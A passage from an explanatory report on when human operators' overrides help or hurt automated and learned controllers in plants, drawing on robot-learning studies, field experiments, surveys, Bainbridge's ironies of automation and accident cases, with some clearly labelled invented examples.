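during an intervention and leaves out $b$ at other times. Because the future part of the sum always comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, the bonus cannot spread back to earlier steps. On physical arms, the method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives, with about 30% less human effort. A single person supervised the training on the three main physical tasks, so these results say little about differences between supervisors.

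Both signals carry a risk in a plant. Like the penalty for replaced actions discussed earlier, the penalty here would discourage efficient but unfamiliar moves, and a bonus would teach the controller to favour whatever operators do. Q-OIL's bonus loses influence as interventions become rarer, but its influence would not fade in a plant where operators override at a constant rate for years.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, decide how closely to copy people by how consistent they are. Their method fits a model to the human actions and requires the controller to satisfy

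$$\lVert \pi(s)-h(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_h(s)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the controller's action, $h(s)$ is the average human action in that state, $\sigma_h(s)$ is the spread of the human actions, and $\kappa$ is a constant. In plant terms, if operators always set a valve between 38% and 42% in some condition, the controller has to stay near 40%. If their settings range from 20% to 60%, it can mostly follow its own estimate of what works. Consistency does not guarantee that people are right, though, as the operators in Iowa found.

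Zhao and colleagues tested the method on eight physical robot-arm tasks. It reached 90% success in at most half the time taken by an earlier method that learns from human corrections without checking their consistency. In the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, it succeeded every time after an hour of training. A controller that only copied corrections fell to 40% success on this task as poor corrections accumulated. In another task, copying people with a fixed weight sped up early learning but led to worse results later. Xiao and colleagues may have avoided a similar decline by letting the grower's weight fall to zero.

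The supervisor's skill also mattered. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. Zhao's method reached about 74% success across the two operators. The method that only copied corrections averaged 63% after an hour, with the low end of its range at 40%. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because it used only two operators and one training run for each.

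The researchers also noticed that the timing of interventions affected how well the controllers learned. People who corrected every small mistake slowed training and made the controller rely on their help. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure in which operators were to complete the first three to five attempts themselves, and then let the robot go badly wrong without helping until the attempt ran out of time. If the robot went wrong twice in the same place, the operators were to step in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, they were to demonstrate the whole task again.

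This advice fits the earlier point about missing experience, but it rests only on what the team noticed in practice. They did not compare different timings in a controlled test, and they admit that operators could not follow the procedure strictly.

### When a poor decision is useful information

A person who makes worse decisions than the controller can still have information the controller lacks. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove that the best policy that takes a person's intended action into account always does at least as well as the best policy that ignores it. This is because the intended action is extra information, which the controller can disregard if it is useless.

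An invented example shows how this works. A pump is equally likely to be sound or damaged. No sensor detects the damage, but an operator standing nearby can hear it. The table shows the plant's useful output from each action.

| Action | Pump sound | Pump damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Run fast | 10 | 2 |
| Run slowly | 6 | 8 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The controller can't distinguish a sound pump from a damaged one. It always runs the pump slowly, because that yields 7 on average and running it fast yields 6. The operator runs a sound pump fast but overreacts to a damaged one by stopping it, which yields only 5 on average. If the plant has to choose between them, the controller is the better choice.

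In a third option, the operator indicates what they would do, and the controller uses this to infer the pump's condition. If the operator would run the pump fast, it must be sound, so the controller runs it fast and scores 10. If the operator would stop the pump, it must be damaged, so the controller runs it slowly and scores 8. The average score is 9, which is higher than either the operator or the controller could achieve alone.

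The clue is still useful if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the operator also wants to stop a sound pump one time in four. When the operator wants to stop a pump, the probability that it is damaged is then 80%, and running it slowly is still the best response. The average falls to 8.5, which is still well above 7.

In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a simulated doctor decides whether to give a drug. The doctor knows the patient's mood and financial situation, but the controller does not receive this information. The doctor's decisions earned a total reward of 4,649, less than the 12,147 from choosing at random. The controller alone earned 12,162. When it also received the doctor's intended decision, it earned 19,650 by always choosing the opposite. The case is artificial, since few experts are so reliably wrong, but it shows that a person who makes poor decisions can still provide useful information.

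The benefit disappears if the person's decision depends only on things the controller can also observe. In the pump example, a vibration sensor that detected the damage would make the operator's opinion unnecessary. The simulated controller also earned more when it could ask the doctor more often, with 13,023 at a limit of 10% of the time and 15,580 at a limit of 50%. Researchers have since trained systems to decide when to ask for help.

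Using intentions in this way has limits in a real plant. The controller needs records of both what operators intended and what the plant did, so that it can learn what their intentions reveal. Operators may change what they ask for once they realise that the controller reinterprets it. The approach suits suggestions about setpoints or speeds but not emergency stops, because a stop button has to stop the pump even if the controller calculates that running it slowly would be better.

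### Differences between these experiments and a plant

Zhao's robots trained for 40 to 65 minutes per task, and an attempt lasted at most 200 steps, so a supervisor could soon see whether a correction had worked. Lettuce growers learn the profit from a crop only after weeks. Xiao and colleagues point out that growers who want to give quick feedback have to judge by a more immediate sign, such as current growth, which is a different goal from profit. Operators of slow processes also find it harder than someone steering a robot arm to learn whether their past corrections worked, although they have more time to think before they act.

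Mistakes also have worse consequences in a plant. Zhao and colleagues could let a robot fail because software kept the arm inside a box of safe positions and the attempt soon ended. Letting a controller fail on a distillation column could spoil hours of production. Engineers could allow failures in a simulator, but on the real plant they could allow only mistakes that stay well inside its limits.

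Plant operators' experience could help them make better corrections than the participants who supervised the simulated arms. Those participants had to steer using two camera views and a simplified control, and some of their poor corrections may have been slips of the hand. An operator typing in a familiar setpoint is less likely to make such a slip. However, experience of manual control helps less when the controller works in a way no person does, like the one at Yokkaichi that moves two valves at once, and plant operators may have to correct controllers of this kind.

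The most important difference is that people in these experiments corrected controllers that were still learning. The figure of 51.8–69.9% comes from comparing people with a robot that often had not yet learned what to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the human actions with what the fully trained controllers would have done in the same positions, and the controllers' actions generally scored at least as high. In ordinary conditions, corrections of the same quality would therefore be more likely to do harm in a plant whose controller is already well trained.

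Operators of such a plant would probably step in less often, though, and mainly after something unusual, such as a sensor failure that never occurred in the controller's training. People might do much better than the controller in those cases, but the robot and greenhouse experiments cannot show whether they would, because the researchers tested the finished controllers without human help.

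## Field studies of people overriding automated decisions

Plant operators have been overriding deployed automatic controllers for decades, mostly on units that use advanced process control (APC). Economists and management researchers have also run field experiments in which people could override thermostats and stock decisions. Few of these systems are learned controllers of physical equipment. APC runs real plants but usually plans with a model that engineers fitted. The thermostats followed schedules that households had entered, and the stock decisions involved no machinery. The studies are better evidence of when and why people override than of how much overriding degrades a learned controller's performance.

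### APC that operators switch off or confine

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a Shell survey in which advanced process control (APC) was running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which it was running 77% of the time. Some companies deliberately turned APC off for a week at a time to keep operators in practice, according to Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*.

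The benefits of advanced process control (APC) fall further than its running time. Oil & Gas Journal reports that APC commonly loses half its value within three years. Honeywell's white paper *Advanced Process Control* cites a survey of users whose benefits fell by 30–50% over the same period. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* estimates that in some cases less than 10% of installed APC is active or optimised. All three publications promote monitoring software or consulting, which is an incentive to emphasise failure.

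Based on these figures, much of the loss appears to occur while the controller is on. A controller that runs 77% of the time and delivers 50% of its original benefit has lost 50 percentage points of that benefit. If the benefit were proportional to running time, switching the controller off would account for 23 of those points, and the other 27 would be lost during hours logged as normal operation. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different surveys.

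Narrowed limits are one reason operators leave controllers off. In *Switching off*, Boder, an advanced process control consultant, describes a refinery where operators had left an optimiser off for a long time. It coordinated several controllers on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The operators had gradually tightened the upper and lower limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had nothing to adjust. Boder says this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

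A limit that an operator tightens on one difficult night can stay in place long after the reason for it has gone. In an example with invented numbers, the steam flow to a distillation column may vary between 40 and 60 tonnes an hour, and each tonne away from the best flow costs $10 an hour. An operator narrows the range to between 48 and 52. This costs nothing while the best flow is 50, but when a change of feed moves the best flow to 58, the controller can't raise the flow above 52 and the plant loses $60 an hour.

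Operators often have sound reasons for stepping in. The controller may lack a constraint that matters to them, or its model may no longer fit because the plant runs at a different rate or a heat exchanger has fouled. A valve may stick, or an analyser may give false readings. The company's goal may also have changed. A controller tuned to maximise output can behave badly when the goal is to minimise costs, because the plant then runs against different limits.

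At a North American pulp mill that McKinsey describes, most operators distrusted the advanced process control (APC) system and ran the mill by hand. A review found that critical sensors had never been calibrated and several controllers were set up improperly, so the distrust was at least partly justified. The mill fixed these faults, trained the operators and told them to use the controllers, and throughput rose 15% within 12 weeks. Because the mill made these changes together, the increase does not show how much manual operation had reduced throughput.

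Other reasons have more to do with habit. Boder has seen operators switch off a working controller because they preferred to run the unit themselves. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference abstract, describes operators returning to old routines within months of the vendor leaving, and sites disabling APC after an incident it did not cause. Operators also tend to switch off a whole controller when only one part is working poorly, so large controllers are more likely to be switched off than small ones.

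Some cases are harder to classify. Boder considers it reasonable for operators to turn off a controller that nobody has explained to them, for example because they were away during the training. McKinsey describes a smelter where operators kept the temperature limits very cautious because molten slag that cools too far solidifies and stops production. This wasted heat, but wide limits would have been dangerous because the temperature control was poor at the time. Operators can also tighten the limits until the controller performs badly, then complain about its performance and switch it off.

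Most plants leave the limits unlocked, but a few sites lock most of them, so that operators can only turn the controller on or off and change the essential limits. This prevents operators from gradually tightening the limits. An operator who dislikes what the controller is doing also has to switch it off, which forces engineers to deal with the cause. The disadvantage, according to Boder, is that good operators lose the freedom to manage the constraints themselves.

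None of these figures isolates the effect of an override, because operators step in most often when the plant or the controller is already in difficulty. Experiments with random assignment can avoid this problem.

### Smart thermostats in Californian homes

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed two such experiments with 1,385 households that had volunteered for a free smart thermostat. Of the 1,379 with electricity records, a random 689 were offered the device and professional installation. The other 690 kept their old thermostats.

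Only 73% of the homes that received the offer ended up with the device, and those that declined may have differed from the rest. Leaving them out would have undone the random assignment. The usual solution is to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, and then scale up the difference:

$$\text{effect of a thermostat}=\frac{\bar E_{\text{offer}}-\bar E_{\text{no offer}}}{\text{share of offers that led to installation}}$$

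where $\bar E$ is a group's average energy use. If the homes with an offer used 0.73% less energy, each installed thermostat would have saved 1%. Brandon and colleagues used a more elaborate version that also adjusted for weather and for each household's earlier use.

Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. In 18 months of data, the estimated effect was a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, and neither differed reliably from zero. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving. The electricity estimate has a margin of error of almost 4% of average use in either direction, so it is consistent with a 1.3% saving, although Brandon and colleagues write that their fullest model rejects that saving.

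Overrides may explain why so little was saved. In logs from 372 homes, households had programmed fairly energy-efficient schedules, with average settings that met the US Department of Energy's advice. But they overrode those schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, because they randomly assigned thermostats, not overrides. In Northern California, the tenth of households that overrode most often used 32% more gas than the control group. But a household that likes warm rooms will override a cool schedule and burn more gas whatever thermostat it has. Households that rarely overrode did not use significantly less gas than the control group. Households for which the researchers had no logs, including homes that never received the device, used 12% more than the control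 group, so differences between households can evidently produce large gaps without overrides. Brandon and colleagues warn against interpreting these comparisons as cause and effect.

Some overrides made good sense because a fixed schedule could not account for when people would be home. A small number of households came home at a different time each day. They scheduled a temperature of about 55°F every morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and overrode it when they returned.

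The households cared about comfort as well as energy. An override that warms a cold room counts as a failure in an energy trial, even though it makes the person in the room more comfortable. An operator who runs a chiller colder than a learned controller would may likewise be protecting something that the controller's reward leaves out.

The thermostats did reduce electricity use by 4% on the 18 days when the utility asked its customers to cut back. The hourly pattern suggests that households used less before the peak period began and then gave up part of the saving before the period ended. The result may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many subgroups and alerts from the state's grid operator had no such effect.

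### Merchants who can overrule a stock decision

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, directly tested the effect of overrides. A car parts retailer used software to flag products for removal from particular stores, but its merchants could keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the other 85%. Because every product appeared in both groups, the merchants' choice of which products to keep could not distort the comparison.

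The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. In one version of the analysis, the gain on a growing product in an average store was about 2.5 to 4 times the loss on an older one. Because the overall effect was negative, growing products must have been a small minority.

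A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming old enough to need it. For an older part, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows. By allowing overrides only on growing products, the company could have kept the gains and avoided most of the losses.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite overall result in another large experiment at a chain selling car parts. Letting merchants change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

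The difference may come from where people intervened. A merchant who expects demand to rise can adjust the forecast and let the algorithm weigh the other factors it was built to consider, whereas one who replaces the decision has to weigh everything without help. In a cooling plant, the equivalent of adjusting the forecast would be to tell the controller that the building will be closed tomorrow instead of typing in a chiller temperature. But the two experiments also differed in the kind of decision the software made, so they do not establish that the point of intervention explains the results. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast did not necessarily mean more profit, so judging operators only by how well they predict could be misleading.

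In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. A planner who makes a large cut probably has a specific reason, such as a lost customer, whereas a small increase may mostly reflect optimism. The data came from ordinary practice, without random assignment.

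### Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used

$$g\approx\frac{\bar x_{\text{together}}-\bar x_{\text{best alone}}}{s}$$

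where $\bar x$ is an average score and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people and AI together would score about 2.3 points less than the better of the two alone.

That is a demanding baseline. The combination can fall short of it and still do better than people working alone.

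The average also includes both gains and losses. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong, though the pattern doesn't prove it. The combination showed losses in decision-making and better results in creating content, which has little in common with running a plant.

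Vaccaro and colleagues included studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. If AI systems have improved at the same tasks since then, a person's involvement will now worsen the result on more of them. Participants in experiments of this kind also usually make separate judgements, so one mistake does not make the next decision harder, whereas in a plant it can.

### When overriding pays

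An override helps if the person has information the system lacks, but a policy of allowing overrides pays only if people can tell those cases from the rest. Let $q$ be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Suppose that people override a share $h$ of the wrong decisions and a share $f$ of the right ones, that each correct override gains $G$, and that each unnecessary one loses $L$. Overriding pays on average when

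$$q\,h\,G>(1-q)\,f\,L\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{f}>\frac{(1-q)\,L}{q\,G}$$

If 5% of the decisions are wrong and $G$ equals $L$, overrides help on balance only if people are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. An operator who catches 80% of the mistakes can then override at most 4.2% of the right decisions without doing net harm. If the system improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99 and the limit falls to 0.8%. Operators who helped before the improvement can therefore do harm after it, even if they behave the same way.

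The required ratio also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 5% of decisions are wrong, but leaving a wrong one in place does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary override. The required ratio falls to 0.95, and even overriding at random would slightly improve the average outcome. A stop button for dangerous conditions therefore needs a different standard from a setpoint change that saves energy.

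Some automated errors are easy to recognise. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny. A person checking those prices would have caught the mistakes and rarely blocked a sensible price.

Learned controllers can be harder to judge because their good decisions may also look wrong, as they did to the operators in Iowa. An operator who overrides every action that looks strange will have a high $f$ in such a plant, even with long experience of manual control. Engineers could estimate $h$ and $f$ in a simulator by showing operators a mix of sound and faulty actions and recording which ones they override.

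## Operator skill and attention, and what accidents show

Whether an override helps depends on how well the operator can tell a controller's mistakes from its good decisions. Operators learn to tell the difference largely by running the plant themselves, and automation takes away much of that practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process plant can make the remaining human work harder. In her account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which often include handling abnormal conditions. They have to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

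Taking over from the controller requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so a former expert may control the plant like a beginner after a long period of monitoring.

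A small invented example shows how an error of judgement causes the swings. Suppose that a temperature is 4 degrees too high and that the operator always works from a reading one step old. If each correction removes a fraction $k$ of the error in that reading, the error develops as

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,e_{t-1}$$

With $k$ at 0.25, the error falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75. An out-of-practice operator who uses 0.9 gets an error of 0.4 after one step, which looks like a success, but the next errors are −3.2, −3.6, −0.7, 2.5 and 3.1. If $k$ is above 1, the swings grow. During these swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the corrections were too large. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

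Operators also need knowledge of the process. Bainbridge argued that people remember how a process behaves only if they use the knowledge often, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, because the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators in manual control also have a mental picture of the plant's present state and what they expect it to do next. This picture takes time to build, and some operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller starts without that picture.

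Bainbridge pointed to studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on alarms to detect problems, and someone must notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

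Checking the controller's decisions is harder still. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, but they still ask a person to monitor how well it performs. If a computer considers more factors than an operator can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The learned controller in the chiller plants compared up to 100,000 possible actions every five minutes, far more than anyone could compare by hand.

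Bainbridge concluded that when operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Learned controllers are usually designed for efficiency instead, and people can't easily follow them. A controller that retrains every day may also change its behaviour, so that an operator's idea of what is normal goes out of date.

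Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much operators' skill matters to them, since it gives them confidence that they can take over and affects their standing at work. Some overrides may therefore have little to do with the controller's performance. They could even preserve skills that the plant will need later, although they would reduce its efficiency in the meantime.

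### Measuring the loss of skill

The Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to test whether APC weakens operators' skills. Dave Strobhar, who founded the center, described the results in the interview with Chemical Processing.

Henry's participants, who were engineering students, spent about three weeks learning to run a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquids, through a distributed control system. Once their performance was steady, he divided them into groups that spent different lengths of time with advanced process control running the column for them. After one week, they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from 60% to about 30%, and it was at the same level after three weeks and after six.

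Strobhar does not give the number of students or explain how Henry measured accuracy. He expects experienced operators to perform better than students but to show the same pattern. That is plausible, but people who learned a task three weeks ago may forget it faster than those who have done it for twenty years. The levelling off offers only limited reassurance, because six weeks is short compared with the years a controller may run, and research on other tasks has found that losses continue to grow over a year or more without practice.

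The center's backers have mixed interests. According to Wright State University's *How to build a better operator* (2012), Beville Engineering, a firm that specialises in operator performance, manages the center, and its members are mainly petroleum companies but include the control-system suppliers ABB, Emerson and Yokogawa. Strobhar works for Beville. The suppliers have little reason to want evidence that APC weakens operators, but Beville may benefit from it.

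Operators' skills decline so quickly that it is hard to maintain them by occasionally turning APC off. A plant that turned it off for a week would lose its benefit for that week, and by Henry's figures, operators could lose much of the regained skill within two weeks of turning it back on. Strobhar suggests that an hour of manual control during a shift might work better, but he says there are no data yet on how often operators need it.

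He also quotes an operator who said that APC makes good operators better and bad ones worse. An operator who already understands the column can use the time APC saves to think further ahead, whereas a new one may never learn how the column behaves. Henry's study did not test this difference because all his participants were beginners.

### What the computer should take over

Even a skilled operator may fail to notice that the plant needs intervention. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, review evidence that people who only monitor a system are often slower to respond to failures than people who are controlling it. They attribute this partly to a loss of *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

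They then tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that got through. There were too many boxes to stop them all, so the students had to plan. The ten versions differed in whether the person, the computer or both did each of four jobs: monitoring the screen, thinking of strategies, choosing one and carrying it out.

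The students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out their plans. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped think of strategies. They let the most boxes through under fully manual control. Kaber and Endsley expected the results to apply to process control, but a ten-minute game with boxes is very different from running a distillation column, where operators have more time and mistakes take longer to appear.

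Advisory mode can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators did worse with computer support, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In other studies she reviewed, automation helped most when people were busy. An autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator, but people controlling a single loop did better by hand.

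People may not accept help when it is most useful. Another study that Bainbridge quotes found that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If plant operators behave this way, many overrides will come from people with little time to think about them.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues tested an AI advisory system that included learned controllers. They simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and gave 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, three faults to handle. Of these, 23 used on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also received the system's advice.

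The system combines a hand-built model with reinforcement learning. The model uses physical equations and probabilities to predict the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead and compares actions by their expected cost. It recommends a range for each setting, and a learned controller then proposes a value. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the nitrogen flow that maintains the pressure fell. The model recommended between 4 and 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, and the learned controller proposed 5.6. If the controller had proposed a value outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range.

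The table shows how long participants took on average to make the first required move, such as switching a valve to manual.

| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Failed nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Failed temperature control | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The improvement was statistically reliable for the first two faults but not for the third, which was the most complicated and required help from outside the control room.

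During each scenario, the researchers also asked participants about the plant's current state and what would happen next. The group with AI advice scored lower on this measure of situation awareness. The two groups' ratings of their own awareness afterwards did not differ, so those who understood less may not have realised it. Such an operator may act confidently on a poor understanding of the plant.

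Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced workload, but their results support this only weakly. Participants rated six aspects of workload, and only frustration was reliably lower with the advice. The overall score did not differ.

The effect on awareness is also uncertain. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that a similar system increased situation awareness among 47 participants. Abbas worked on both papers, and they probably describe the same experiment, so the conclusion seems to depend on which measurements the researchers emphasise.

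None of the three scenarios tested what participants would do if the advice stayed wrong or disappeared halfway through. Lower awareness would do the most damage in those situations. A test could remove the advice without warning and compare how the two groups handled the next fault.

### Too little trust and too much

Operators who distrust a good controller override it needlessly, as the staff at Yokkaichi might have done when they phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Too much trust leads operators to miss the occasions when they should step in. Kaber and Endsley write that such trust usually develops around very reliable automation, because operators rarely see it fail.

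An operator who trusts the controller more overrides fewer good decisions but lets more wrong ones through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator scores each of the controller's decisions by how wrong it looks. Good decisions average 0 and wrong ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A distrustful operator overrides any decision that scores above 1, while a trusting one overrides only those above 2. An operator who is out of practice sees less difference between good and wrong decisions, so the wrong ones average only 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong.

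| Operator | Wrong decisions overridden | Good decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Practised, distrustful | 42 | 151 |
| Practised, trusting | 25 | 22 |
| Out of practice, distrustful | 25 | 151 |
| Out of practice, trusting | 8 | 22 |

If a needless override is as harmful as missing a wrong decision by the controller, only the practised, trusting operator does more good than harm. If missing a wrong decision is 20 times as harmful, the practised, distrustful operator does best. Practice improves the result at either level of trust.

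Surveys suggest that distrust of AI is common among data-centre operators. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, asked operators whether they would trust an adequately trained AI to make operational decisions. FOSS Force (2024) reports that the share answering yes fell from 76% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024.

The institute then replaced this question with one about particular uses. In Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, 14% of 630 respondents would let AI change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. 35% would let it control equipment, for example by choosing cooling setpoints within a fixed range, and 73% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The 35% figure is more relevant to setpoint controllers like the one in the chiller plants.

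A year later, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 16% favoured letting AI change configurations and 31% favoured letting it control setpoints. With about 600 respondents each year, the changes in these two figures from the previous year could easily be due to chance. The share who would allow AI none of the listed uses rose from 6% to 9%.

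These answers may be weak evidence about learned controllers, because the survey did not specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many respondents were thinking of errors by consumer chatbots, and they expect opinions to change as operators gain experience with specialised tools. At Yokkaichi, the operators' nervousness faded with use. Another limitation is that the survey asked people what they would permit, not how often they override a running controller.

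### When automation hides a failure

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can conceal a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, the cooling coil should deliver air at 55°F with its valve normally 40% open, but if dirt builds up in the coil, the controller might have to open the valve five percentage points further every week. The air would stay at 55°F for twelve weeks, and an operator who watched only the temperature would see nothing wrong. The valve would then be fully open, and the air would begin to warm because the controller could not add more cooling. A person working the valve by hand would probably have noticed that it needed to open further each week.

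The hidden fault also makes an override riskier. If an operator takes over in the eleventh week and returns the valve to its usual 40%, the coil will deliver far too little cooling. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements. Here, an alarm on the valve's position could give weeks of warning.

Kaber and Endsley describe a near-crash with a similar cause. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not recognise how serious the situation was while the autopilot was flying. When the autopilot was no longer flying, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control close to the sea.

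They also discuss a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The wing flaps and slats, which need to be extended for take-off, were set wrongly. A warning system should have alerted the crew, but it failed, and they had not checked the settings themselves. Only one person on board survived. The crash is an example of the problem Bainbridge raised about who notices when an alarm stops working.

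In both cases, the crew acted too late or not at all, so the accidents are evidence about relying too much on automation. They don't show what harm comes from overriding a controller that is working well. Kaber and Endsley also list the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among accidents that investigators have attributed to operators' poor understanding of what the process or its automation was doing.

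Operators still need that understanding when they have written procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that badly designed or badly used procedures contributed to the explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform and at the Longford gas plant. Bainbridge thought it contradictory to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

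All of these systems used fixed automation, so the accidents are evidence about how people monitor machines, not about how learned controllers fail. A learned controller could mask a fault in more ways than the cooling valve does, because it can adjust many settings at once. If it spreads the compensation over twelve setpoints, each may move too little to look unusual.

### Accidents involving learned controllers

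The favourable records of learned controllers are too short to show that accidents are rare. If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in a period $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3, so a period without any events is reasonable evidence only that the rate is below

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Zhan and colleagues recorded no limit violations in 2,000 hours of closed-loop tests in a data centre, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 violations per thousand hours, or about 13 a year. ENEOS reported no problems in four years at Yokkaichi, which is compatible with a serious problem as often as every 16 months. The true rates may be far lower than these upper limits. But a chemical company would normally want accidents to be much rarer than one every 16 months, and no single plant could demonstrate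 that within a controller's working life. Changes to the controller weaken the estimate further, because experience with an old version may not apply to a new one.

Combining the records of many plants would help if operators published them. Donnellan and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the few organisations with experience of specialised AI in data centres are reluctant to share results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. In their 2025 survey, they write that companies often don't report outages, or give few details when they do. A small number of public reports is therefore weak evidence that accidents are rare.

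Outage statistics can also hide a controller's part in a failure. The 2026 survey sorts outages by primary cause, with categories such as power, cooling, network and fire, but none for control software. If a server room overheated, the operator would probably report a cooling failure whether a learned controller was at fault or a person had overridden it while it was working properly. To separate these cases, an incident report would need to record which controller was in charge, what it had proposed and whether anyone had intervened.

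## Automatic limits, checks and fallback control

Operators who watch a reliable controller for months may be slow to notice a fault and out of practice at dealing with it. Engineers can make a plant depend less on operators by having software block dangerous actions and switch to fallback control automatically. If operators can rely on that software, they also have less reason to stop the controller when its actions merely look strange.

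*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, in which a plant stays within its limits on average, from hard safety, in which it stays within them at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety, both while the controller learns and afterwards. A penalty in the reward, like the one Zhan and colleagues used in their data centre, can't guarantee hard safety, so designers add separate checks around the controller.

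### Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms in the cooling system that Google put under direct AI control in 2018. Some act before a command reaches the equipment. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, compares possible actions and discards any it rates as low-confidence. It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators set. The data centre's own control system then checks the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out, so an error in the cloud software alone should not let a bad command through.

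The cloud and the site also communicate constantly. Gamble and Gao don't explain how this helps, but a site that detects a lost connection can switch from the cloud's commands to its own rules.

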